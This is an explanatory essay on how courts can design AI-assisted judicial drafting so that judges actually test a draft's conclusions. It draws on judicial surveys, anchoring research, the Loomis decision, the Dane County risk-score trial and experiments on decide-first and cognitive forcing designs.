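# Designing AI-assisted judicial drafting so that judges test their conclusions

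## How judges draft with AI and why a finished draft can go untested

Judicial drafting is the writing of a court's orders and judgments, including the reasons for them. In many courts, law clerks (junior lawyers who work for a judge) research the law, summarise the case papers and write first drafts, which the judge revises and signs. In recent years, judges and clerks have begun to use large language models (LLMs) for parts of this work. These AI systems are trained on text and write answers, summaries and drafts on request.

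Judges are drawn to AI mainly because it saves time. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved from a domestic violence court to a civil one. He took the civil post assuming he would use AI, because the work was so repetitive and there was so much of it. He also said he does not delegate blindly and keeps telling his staff to check everything.

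Checking everything is harder when the software delivers a complete ruling, with the facts in order and a conclusion at the end. A judge can read such a draft, notice nothing wrong and sign it. Reading for errors is a weaker test than working out whether the conclusion is right, and several courts, companies and researchers have proposed ways to make the stronger test part of drafting.

### One motion, from filing to ruling

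In an invented case, a forklift driver reports faulty brakes to a safety regulator on 20 March, and the warehouse company fires her on 31 March. She sues for retaliation. The company moves for summary judgment, asking the judge to rule without a trial on the ground that no reasonable jury could find for her. Her manager has testified that on 3 March, before she complained, he decided to dismiss her for lateness. The company files 1,800 pages of testimony, emails and timesheets with the motion. Her lawyer files an opposition, and the company replies.

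Somebody in the judge's office now has to find every passage on when the manager made up his mind, and the precedents on dismissals that closely follow a complaint. An AI research tool takes both questions in ordinary language and returns passages or cases, usually with a written answer on top.

Then somebody puts the events in order. The wording of this chronology can settle the motion in this case, even though the task looks clerical and an LLM can do it in minutes. An entry that reads "3 March: manager decides to dismiss" resolves the one disputed fact in the company's favour. "Manager testifies that he decided on 3 March" would leave it open. A summary of the papers can do the same damage by omitting evidence. Suppose an email of 24 March, on page 1,140, shows the manager asking the personnel office what his options are. That email is the driver's best evidence, and a two-page summary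 may leave it out.

A clerk or a model uses these materials to write a bench memo, which sets out the facts, issues and arguments of the case for the judge. Some courts also issue a tentative ruling, which they may change after hearing argument. At the hearing, the judge questions both lawyers. Federal judges are trying AI for procedural histories, jury instructions and hearing questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), and one magistrate judge in Florida used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

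The software drafts the reasons last, setting out the background, legal standard and analysis and ending with "motion granted". The judge edits and signs the draft. By then the judge may know the 1,800 pages only through what the software selected from them, and careful editing of the order will not restore the email on page 1,140 that the software left out.

### What the software does

Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions. When it writes a sentence about summary judgment, it produces words that fit the context. It doesn't consult a law library unless someone has connected it to one. What it writes is usually true, but sometimes it includes a normal-looking citation to a case that doesn't exist. Lawyers and engineers use the term "hallucination" for invented content that an AI system presents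 as fact. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) includes one judge's account of a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first finds relevant documents and then writes its answer from them. Typically the software splits a case record or a library of judgments into short passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the best-matching passages and gives them to the model with the question. The answer can then include a reference to each passage, which the reader can open.

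RAG can still fail in two ways. The search may miss a passage, as could easily happen with an email whose author never uses the word "dismiss", or the model may misstate the right passage after the search finds it. Jaitley and colleagues similarly argue that access to real cases lets vendors of products for lawyers reduce the risk of fake ones, but that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a case decided, are harder to remove.

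### How many judges work this way

The best US figures come from the same survey. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire to 502 federal judges, and 112 responded. They drew the sample at random, in proportion to each type of judge, from the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges they could identify. Linna says in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first survey of a random sample of federal judges on the subject.

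Of the 112, 61.6% used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The table matches the tasks they reported to the steps of the forklift motion. The figures for chronologies and summaries come from LawSites, a legal technology news site, and the rest come from Jaitley and colleagues.

| Step | Task | Share of judges using AI for it |
|---|---|---|
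| Search | Legal research | 30.0% |
| Search | Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Chronology | Timelines and chronologies | 5.5% |
| Summary | Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Draft reasons | Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Draft reasons | Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Decision | Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Decision | Making decisions | 1.8% |

Since 110 judges answered this question, 1.8% is two people. Taken at face value, almost no federal judge drafts rulings with AI.

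The true figure may be higher. On this question, 51% of judges said they did not use AI in their work, yet only 38.4% had answered "never" for every listed tool. Fifteen of the judges who said they did not use AI had reported, a few questions earlier, using at least one of the tools, and three of those fifteen used one every week. Judges may also miss AI use by their staff. They reported that 39.8% of chambers had someone else using AI for legal research, but some added that they did not know what their staff did, and Jaitley and colleagues expect judges to under-report staff use more often than they exaggerate it. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI on orders that turned out to contain errors. Another 390 judges did not respond to the survey. Those who let a model write their orders have an obvious motive not to answer, although enthusiasts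 may have been keener than average to reply, which would make the survey overstate use. LawSites gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which covers only random sampling error.

Other American figures are less precise. In a 2025 Thomson Reuters Institute survey of 443 state and local judges and court staff, 17% said their court was using generative AI (LawSites, *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises*, 2025). Minnesota Lawyer (2026) explained that a national count hardly exists because courts do not disclose all use and judges often decide for themselves whether to adopt a tool.

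AI use is much more common among judges in Brazil. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that about 84% of 1,041 judges surveyed by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, use AI. Of those users, 67.3% draft with it, or a little over half of all respondents. Motta compares the 84% with 13.3% in 2024. The real rise was probably less steep, because an earlier council report, examined in *O uso da inteligência artificial pelos tribunais e juízes brasileiros* (Cardoso, 2026), had already found that about half of judges and staff had tried generative AI.

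Among the Brazilian users, 97.1% say that they always review what the AI produces. In *Judicial use of generative AI*, a National Center for State Courts (NCSC) summary of interviews with 13 American state and federal judges who adopted AI early, all 13 likewise agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". But a judge who spends four minutes reading the draft and one who spends an hour going through the record could both honestly say that they always review.

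### A false citation and a weak conclusion

Suppose the draft in the forklift case cites a precedent that does not exist. A clerk types the citation into a legal database and finds nothing. The check takes a minute, has a definite answer, and requires no knowledge of the case. Software can do much of it too.

Now suppose that every case in the draft is real and every quotation accurate, and the draft concludes that no reasonable jury could find for the driver because the manager decided on 3 March. The only evidence for that date is the testimony of the manager she accuses, and the email of 24 March points the other way. At summary judgment, the judge is supposed to leave that sort of conflict to a jury. Checking the draft against a legal database would not reveal this error. To find it, the judge has to ask what else the evidence could show, a question the draft appeared to have settled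 already.

Some mistakes are harder to catch than a fake citation but easier to catch than a weak conclusion. For example, a draft may cite a real case for something it did not decide, and a reader can catch that by reading and understanding the case. Most public alarm has been about fake citations, which is reasonable because they are embarrassing and easy to prove. Better search and automatic checking should make fake citations less common, but they would not remove weak conclusions.

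### Why a careful judge can miss it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search or judgment. In the forklift case, the judge might never look for the email of 24 March because the chronology has no entry for that day. Or the judge might find the email, briefly doubt the draft, and let it stand because the rest looks thorough.

Anchoring is the pull that the first answer or number a person sees exerts on a later judgment. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested for it in experiments on 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the preliminary work in US federal courts and try some civil cases. Bennett (2014), in *“Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases*, describes how the judges, at a conference, read about an electrician who could no longer walk after a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him,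 and said how much they would award him. The researchers had randomly assigned the judges to two groups. One group only named a figure. The other first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for falling short of $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion was hopeless, given the injuries, but the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, 29.4% less than the other group's $1,249,000. The gap also appears low in the range (a 25th percentile of $288,000 against $500,000) and high in it, so a few extreme awards do not explain it.

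The same experiments tested four other errors of judgment. All four affected the judges, although the judges seemed somewhat less susceptible than lay people to two of them.

Telling judges to ignore a number does not seem to protect them from its influence. Bennett recounts a later experiment in which 113 bankruptcy judges set the interest rate on a restructured loan. All of them read that the original rate was irrelevant. Those who also learned that it had been 21% chose 7.13% on average, while the others chose 6.33%. In German experiments, participants rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand, and the result still affected their sentences. Experienced judges were no less affected than junior lawyers, but they were more certain of their answers.

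In *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026) used a street address as the anchor in a study of 563 judges. The researchers' account in *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the number of judges as 526 and includes the fines. For the same breach of a noise ordinance, the median fine was $1,000 for "Roadhouse 58" and $1,683 for "Roadhouse 11,866". Seven judges fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866.

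It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI drafts, because all these experiments concern numbers and none involved AI. A draft ruling is an argument, with reasons that the judge can inspect. Bennett notes that plausible anchors have a stronger effect than absurd ones, which is a concern because a competent draft is plausible. But he also cites a review of negotiation studies in which anchoring was weaker, though still substantial, among experienced negotiators with plenty of competing information. A judge with two opposing briefs is in a somewhat similar position. Anchoring also does no harm when the draft is correct. The magistrate study therefore supports only the modest claim that legal training and judicial office do not make a person immune to anchoring, and it does not measure how strongly an AI draft influences a judge.

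### Steps that make the judge think

A cognitive intervention is a step built into a tool or procedure to make the judge think a conclusion through before adopting it. Choosing such steps is a kind of mechanism design, which here means designing steps and incentives, not the formal economic theory. The most useful way to distinguish these interventions is by when they act.

Some measures act before the judge sees any AI output. In a decide-first order, the judge records a view before seeing the AI's answer or draft. After reading the briefs in the forklift case, the judge might write, "Deny. A jury could disbelieve the manager about the date." If the draft then comes back "granted", somebody has to explain the disagreement. The anchoring research favours this order, since the Volokh Conspiracy post names never learning of a misleading anchor as the only sure cure for it. The drawback is that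 the judge must get to know the case first, which is much of the work the tool was meant to save, and may then cling to a hasty first view. Training also acts at this stage, by shaping what the judge knows about the tool before opening it.

Other measures act during drafting. A checkpoint is a pause at which the tool shows the judge a question about the case or the judge's own reasoning, such as "What evidence contradicts the date of 3 March?" The tool can also link sentences to their sources, which helps more with misquotation than with bad inference. Or it can show two drafts side by side, one granting the motion and one denying it. The anchoring researchers think counter-anchors do not work well, because people tend to fix on one of the available anchors. It is an open question whether that holds for reasoned drafts, where the second answer brings new arguments.

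The remaining options, which apply before the judge signs, are an on-screen warning, a checklist, or a court rule requiring the judge to verify the text. They are inexpensive and easy to add to an existing routine, but they come after the judge has absorbed the draft's account of the facts. A warning alone also has to overcome whatever kept the 21% figure in those bankruptcy judges' minds.

Whether the judge can skip the step also matters. A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that requires the user to think before continuing, such as a box that stays on the screen until the judge types an answer. A banner that the judge can click away does not qualify. Researchers have compared such features in laboratory experiments, which requires counting both the errors a step prevents and the errors it causes.

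### When a check does harm

Over-reliance on AI is measured as the share of wrong outputs a person accepts, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs they reject. To see why both measures are needed, suppose an AI tool writes 100 draft rulings, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A judge who accepts them all issues 90 correct rulings and has zero under-reliance, but has 100% over-reliance because they accepted all 10 wrong drafts.

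Now the court adds a check that leads the judge to correct 6 of the 10 wrong drafts, so over-reliance falls to 40%. The check also leads the judge to doubt correct drafts and turn 9 of the 90 into wrong rulings, an under-reliance of 10%. The total is 90 + 6 − 9 = 87 correct rulings, three fewer than without the check. The check would still look like a success in a study that reported only over-reliance.

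More generally, let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the check corrects, and *u* the share of right drafts that it spoils. The check raises the number of correct rulings only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *u*.

If 90 of 100 drafts are right and the check corrects 60% of the wrong ones, it increases the number of correct drafts only if it spoils fewer than 6 of the 90 good ones. If only 70 were right, the same check would correct 18 and spoil 7, and the total would rise from 70 to 81. If 98 were right, the total would fall to about 89. A check that helps with a poor tool can therefore do harm with a good one, so as models improve, a court has more reason to save its checks for the drafts most likely to be wrong.

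The arithmetic counts all errors equally, although some matter more to a court than others. If the judge wrongly grants the company's motion, the driver's case is over unless she appeals, whereas wrongly denying it leads to a trial that costs money but may still reach the right result. A court could sensibly accept 87 correct rulings instead of 90 if the errors the check prevented were mostly wrongful dismissals and the errors it caused were mostly unnecessary trials. The example also assumes that somebody knows which 90 drafts were right. An experimenter can arrange that by choosing cases with known answers, but a working court has to rely on appeals, and losing parties do not always appeal.

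## Risk scores in criminal courts and the Wisconsin warning

Courts seldom learn which of their decisions were right. Bail hearings are a partial exception, because a court can later see whether a person it released came back to court and stayed out of trouble. Many American judges also receive a risk score at bail hearings or at sentencing, which is a statistical estimate of how likely people with a similar record are to miss court or offend again. Researchers could therefore study how real judges respond to machine advice well before any judge drafted a ruling with an LLM.

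### What the judge receives

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included a risk assessment by COMPAS, a commercial program. It rated Loomis's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from 1 to 10, and all three scores were high. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the assessment, such as his number of prior arrests (12), but not how the program weighted them, which the company treated as a trade secret.

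Loomis challenged the use of the scores and lost in the Wisconsin Supreme Court (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016). The court stressed that a score describes a group. It quoted the state corrections department's example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, who will get a medium or high violence score even with no violent offence on record.

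The law review article *Judging Risk* notes that American states have made risk assessment tools advisory. A judge can override a score without any special procedure by ordering something else. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of relevant factors that the formula could not take into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected judges to use the same discretion.

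### The trial in Dane County

The strongest field evidence comes from Dane County, also in Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), to their knowledge the first trial of a risk score on judges' real decisions. The PSA uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to produce two six-point scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second formula turns these into a recommendation of either a signature bond, meaning release on a signed promise to return, or cash bail. The judge may accept the recommendation, modify it or ignore it.

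Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the printout to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the arrested person's job, family or record. The first year produced 1,891 cases for analysis, one per arrested person.

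*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendation in both groups, including cases where the judge never saw it.

| Decision and recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge milder than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
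| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In these counts, however, 70% is how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation when the judge had not seen it. Agreement rose to 75.5% when the judge had seen it, and only that rise, about one case in eighteen, can be an effect of the advice. Without the PSA, the judge ordered cash bail in 25.2% of cases, and the PSA would have recommended it in 36.5%. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 57% of the time, so the 70% is only 13 points above chance.

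Whether the extra agreement improved the decisions depends on how it changed two kinds of error, releasing someone who then misbehaves and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. The second error can't be observed in any single case, because nobody knows how a person held to cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomization still lets the researchers compare how often it occurs in the two groups. The share of unnecessary cash bail equals the share of all arrested people who would have behaved on a signature bond, minus the share who received one and did behave. The first share is unknown, but randomization makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

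The difference was small. In the preliminary data of Imai and colleagues, the judge ordered signature bonds for 705 people in each group. Of these, 211 committed a new offence in the group without the PSA, compared with 202 in the group with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no statistically significant change in either kind of error, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that a judge who followed the recommendation in every case would have done worse, imposing substantially more unnecessary cash bail.

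Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the Dane County trial involved a single judge, who saw the PSA in only half the cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who gets advice intermittently may settle into a routine that leaves it out. Raji and Liu also model the possibility that a judge responds less to the tool after seeing many high-risk ratings, or after seeing it make mistakes. They don't show that any of this happened in Dane County, but the trial cannot rule out a larger effect in a court that supplied a score in every case.

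### Virginia, and the judges who beat the algorithm

Virginia added risk assessment to its sentencing guidelines to identify low-risk drug and property offenders who could receive alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that for serious crimes, higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores led to shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

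That last result counts against the expectation that judges will defer more and more over time. But it doesn't show that the judges were correcting the tool's mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac note, for example, that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, although the young are at high risk of reoffending. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) read such deviations as a sign that the judges' goals differed from the algorithm's objective. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance can fully accept the risk estimate and still depart from the recommendation. Other deviations are harder to defend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, race also predicted departures from the advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

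Whether overriding the algorithm helps seems to depend heavily on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges in bail cases and found that a minority of them outperformed the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the three researchers looked for the reason by training a second model with details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and out-of-state addresses. The added details made that model better at predicting the stronger judges' decisions and worse at predicting the weaker judges' decisions. The stronger judges were significantly less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating features. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

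With 62 judges, this is suggestive at best. If it is right, a court can't improve its decisions just by getting judges to override the machine more often, because some judges would make good overrides and others would make bad ones.

### What a 3.2% disagreement rate can and cannot prove

Catalonia's prison system uses a tool called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials reportedly disagreed with its ratings only 3.2% of the time, about a third of the disagreement rate that Wisconsin's corrections department expected from its own staff. The low rate could mean that the Catalan officials were rubber-stamping the ratings, but it isn't enough to show that they were.

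They may have been, but the figure fits very different situations. Suppose officials change 32 of 1,000 ratings. If 30 ratings were wrong and the officials caught them all, over-reliance is zero and they have done almost perfect work. If 300 were wrong, they accepted at least 268 of those, and over-reliance is at least 89%. Nobody can tell which situation applies without knowing how often the tool errs.

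Risk tools in general make many errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six American pretrial instruments that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to fail had received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If RisCanvi performs similarly, the second situation is closer to the truth than the first.

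Even then, "over-reliance" would be a harsh word for much of it. A prisoner whom both the tool and the officials consider low-risk may offend because he loses a job six months later. The officials accepted a wrong rating, but careful thought on the day would not have revealed the error. To show that the tool displaced their judgment, a researcher would need to find out what the officials would have decided without it, as the Dane County trial did for its judge, and whether the file contained evidence against the rating.

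Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance on risk scores, and they think it should calm fears of automation bias. That seems a fair reading of the limited literature on the American tools they reviewed. However, frequent overrides are weak evidence for their conclusion, because a judge could reject 30% of recommendations, all of them sound, and accept every bad one. The unchanged error rates in Dane County are better evidence.

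### The warning and its theory of the judge

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but restricted how. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may it be the deciding factor on whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits in writing, together with five cautions:

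- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs factors and sets scores.
- Scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
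- The developers made COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

The court wanted the list kept up to date as new research appeared.

The warning is based on the idea that judges misuse risk scores because they lack information about them. The opinion quotes the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who argued that people in the justice system will probably misuse these tools unless they fully understand the limits. On this view, a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable will give it less weight and reach a better sentence.

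Loomis's own sentencing counts against the theory. His background report already included a statement that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender is incarcerated. The prosecutor still used the scores in argument. The judge then told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and gave "the risk assessment tools" as one reason for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history.

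When Loomis later asked for a new sentence, the judge said he would have imposed exactly the same one without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and found that the judge had given the score little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The judge may have been right, but he was describing a sentencing that never took place, and people are not good at recognizing what influenced them. The bankruptcy judges who learned of an irrelevant 21% interest rate would probably also have denied that it affected them.

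### Testing the warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's solution in an experiment with 878 American lay people who had jury experience. They used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the risk of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail, with machine advice and, in some conditions, the warning.

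Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that the warning changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence. It did not change their bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Rewriting the warning in accessible language made essentially no difference, even with an added statement that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. The court's warning also did not affect bail decisions when participants saw the prediction from the start instead of first deciding without it. Experiments designed to test the timing of advice are a better test of that, however.

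Giving participants feedback and paying them for correct answers produced a small, weakly significant change. Adding strong graphical warnings made the effect statistically significant, and participants followed the advice less. But they followed it less in the cases where it was closer to the truth, so the strongest warning increased under-reliance.

One plausible reason the warning changed the estimates but not the decisions is that bail is a yes-or-no choice. A participant who lowers an estimate from 70% to 62% may still think that 62% is too high. The machine's advice may also have changed few decisions to begin with, in which case even an excellent warning could look useless. In an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Krishna Gummadi, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's advice.

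The participants were not judges, their decisions sent no one to jail, and they were deciding bail, whereas Loomis was being sentenced. A judge who sees the same warning in every file might learn to use it better than someone who sees it once in an experiment, but might equally stop reading it.

The warning also has a more basic problem, which doesn't depend on the experiment. Its text is the same for every defendant, so it doesn't help the judge find the scores that are wrong. Suppose it leads a judge to reject the same share *r* of right and wrong recommendations, and that rejecting one means choosing the only alternative. Then *c* and *u* both equal *r* in the earlier inequality, (1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *u*, which reduces to 1 − *a* > *a*. Such a warning raises the number of correct decisions only if the tool is wrong more than half the time. To do better, it has to direct the judge to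 look for something in the particular case.

### From a score to a draft

This may not all apply when a machine writes the ruling. A risk score is one number that judges consider alongside their own reasoning, but a draft already contains the reasoning, which changes the judge's role from the outset.

Rejecting a draft takes more work than rejecting a recommendation based on a risk score. The Dane County judge could reject a recommendation by ordering a different bond. In the forklift case, a judge who rejects a draft granting summary judgment has to write a new analysis, or at least explain to a clerk what it should contain. A judge with a full docket therefore has a reason to find the draft acceptable.

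A judge reviewing an AI draft may also have read less of the file than the software processed. In Dane County, the judge had the police affidavit and the lawyers' remarks, neither of which the PSA formula used, and could reject a recommendation because of them. The judge in the forklift case may have seen only the software's summary of the record, and so have no separate information to check the draft against. The modest influence of risk scores is therefore weak evidence that drafts will have only a modest influence too.

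A judge can check the reasoning in a draft more easily than the reasoning behind a risk score. Nobody outside the company could inspect how COMPAS weighed Loomis's record, so a judge who took the warning seriously had no way to look for the fault. The reasons in a draft are on the page, and the evidence against them is in the record. Unlike a future crime, the email of 24 March exists on the day of the ruling, so a judge who looks for it can find it. A warning that prompted such a search might work better on drafts than the *Loomis* warning worked on scores, but no experiment with scores can settle whether it would. The effect would also be harder to measure because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe, it is much more difficult to establish whether an opinion is legally correct than whether somebody reoffended.

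*Loomis* also requires the sentencing judge to explain which factors, apart from the score, independently support the sentence. This is more demanding than a warning because the judge must produce an argument, and a judge who struggles to write it may discover that the decision depended on the score. But the requirement works as a test only if the judge does the writing. An LLM with the same file could take a few seconds to list the seriousness of the offence, the criminal history and the failures on supervision, and the judge could sign the explanation without having tried to reach the sentence without the score.

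## Experiments on when and how to interrupt people using AI advice

A judge who has to decide before seeing the AI's answer can't base that decision on the AI's reasons. Researchers have tested this order on volunteers, along with other interventions such as delays, questions about the AI's reasoning, and pay for correct answers. In most of these experiments, they deliberately made the AI wrong some of the time.

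### Judging before the advice arrives

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 lay people from Spain to judge three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of making threats and one of trespassing. For each case, participants read a short description and seven witness statements. All seven supported the same verdict, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, where its rating contradicted the statements.

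About half of the participants saw the AI's rating first. They confirmed it or changed it to high, medium or low, and then gave their own judgment on a new screen without the rating. This order imitates tools such as RisCanvi, where an official starts from the machine's assessment. The other participants gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating.

A second, larger experiment followed the same design. The table shows the main results of both.

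| Result | Decided first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (150 people)** | | |
| Own judgment correct, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| **Experiment 2 (260 people)** | | |
| Accepted at least one of three wrong ratings | 21.1% | 24.2% |
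| Correct on all three when confirming or changing them | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The first row compares people who had no advice with people who had bad advice, because the decide-first group had not yet seen the AI's rating when they gave those judgments. So although the row looks like strong support for deciding first, it shows only that bad advice does harm, not whether an earlier judgment protects anyone against it.

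The fourth row is a better test, and the advantage mostly disappears there. Once the decide-first participants saw the wrong rating, the share with the right answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly higher than the AI-first group's 34.2%.

Few of them had switched to the AI's answer. Of the 74 people in the decide-first group, 32 were right and 10 accepted the wrong rating, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. A judge ruling on a motion has no "medium" option but can hold a hearing or go back to the record, so doubt may be more useful in court than it was in the experiment.

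Agudo and colleagues preregistered Experiment 2, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements, which made the right answer obvious, but the wrong advice still had an effect. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had already seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 among people who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8 respectively. These shifts of nine or ten points left the average judgment well on the correct side. Right advice no longer made a significant difference to people's own judgments. Whether people saw the rating before or after judging again did not significantly affect how often they accepted or corrected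 wrong ratings.

Agudo and colleagues still recommend that the human make a judgment first and then use the AI for a second opinion, with a third party, such as an auditor or a committee, examining disagreements. Their data support using a third party more strongly than having the human go first, since people who had judged correctly on their own often abandoned the right answer when the AI disagreed.

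Other experiments give more support to deciding first. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate, from 0 to 100, the probability that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Agudo and colleagues report that participants were most accurate when they gave one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. They did worse when they saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it. The results may differ because the advice was wrong in all the crucial cases in the Spanish experiments, so any move towards the AI was a mistake, whereas Green and Chen's algorithm was wrong only some of the time. When two estimates err in opposite directions, a compromise between them can be more accurate than either, and people can compromise only if they have an estimate of their own.

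A person's first view can also be biased. In a related experiment, Green and Chen found that participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. If a judge records a prejudiced view first and the algorithm then agrees, the judge may feel more confident without good reason.

In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, along with its accuracy rate of 68%, and answered again. They changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Agudo and colleagues suspect that answering first helped keep this rate low. But participants also knew that the program was wrong about a third of the time, which gave them good reason to be cautious.

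The 7% may also understate how willing participants were to change their minds, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the participant and the program already agreed. If they disagreed in 30% of cases, for example, participants gave way in 7 out of every 30 disagreements, or nearly a quarter.

### Three ways to hold back an answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three cognitive forcing functions with ordinary explanations. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing something else.

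The three forcing functions each delayed the suggestion differently:

- **Update:** Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. This is the decide-first order.
- **Wait:** Participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.
- **On demand:** Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. The researchers analysed results from 199 online workers.

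| Result | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
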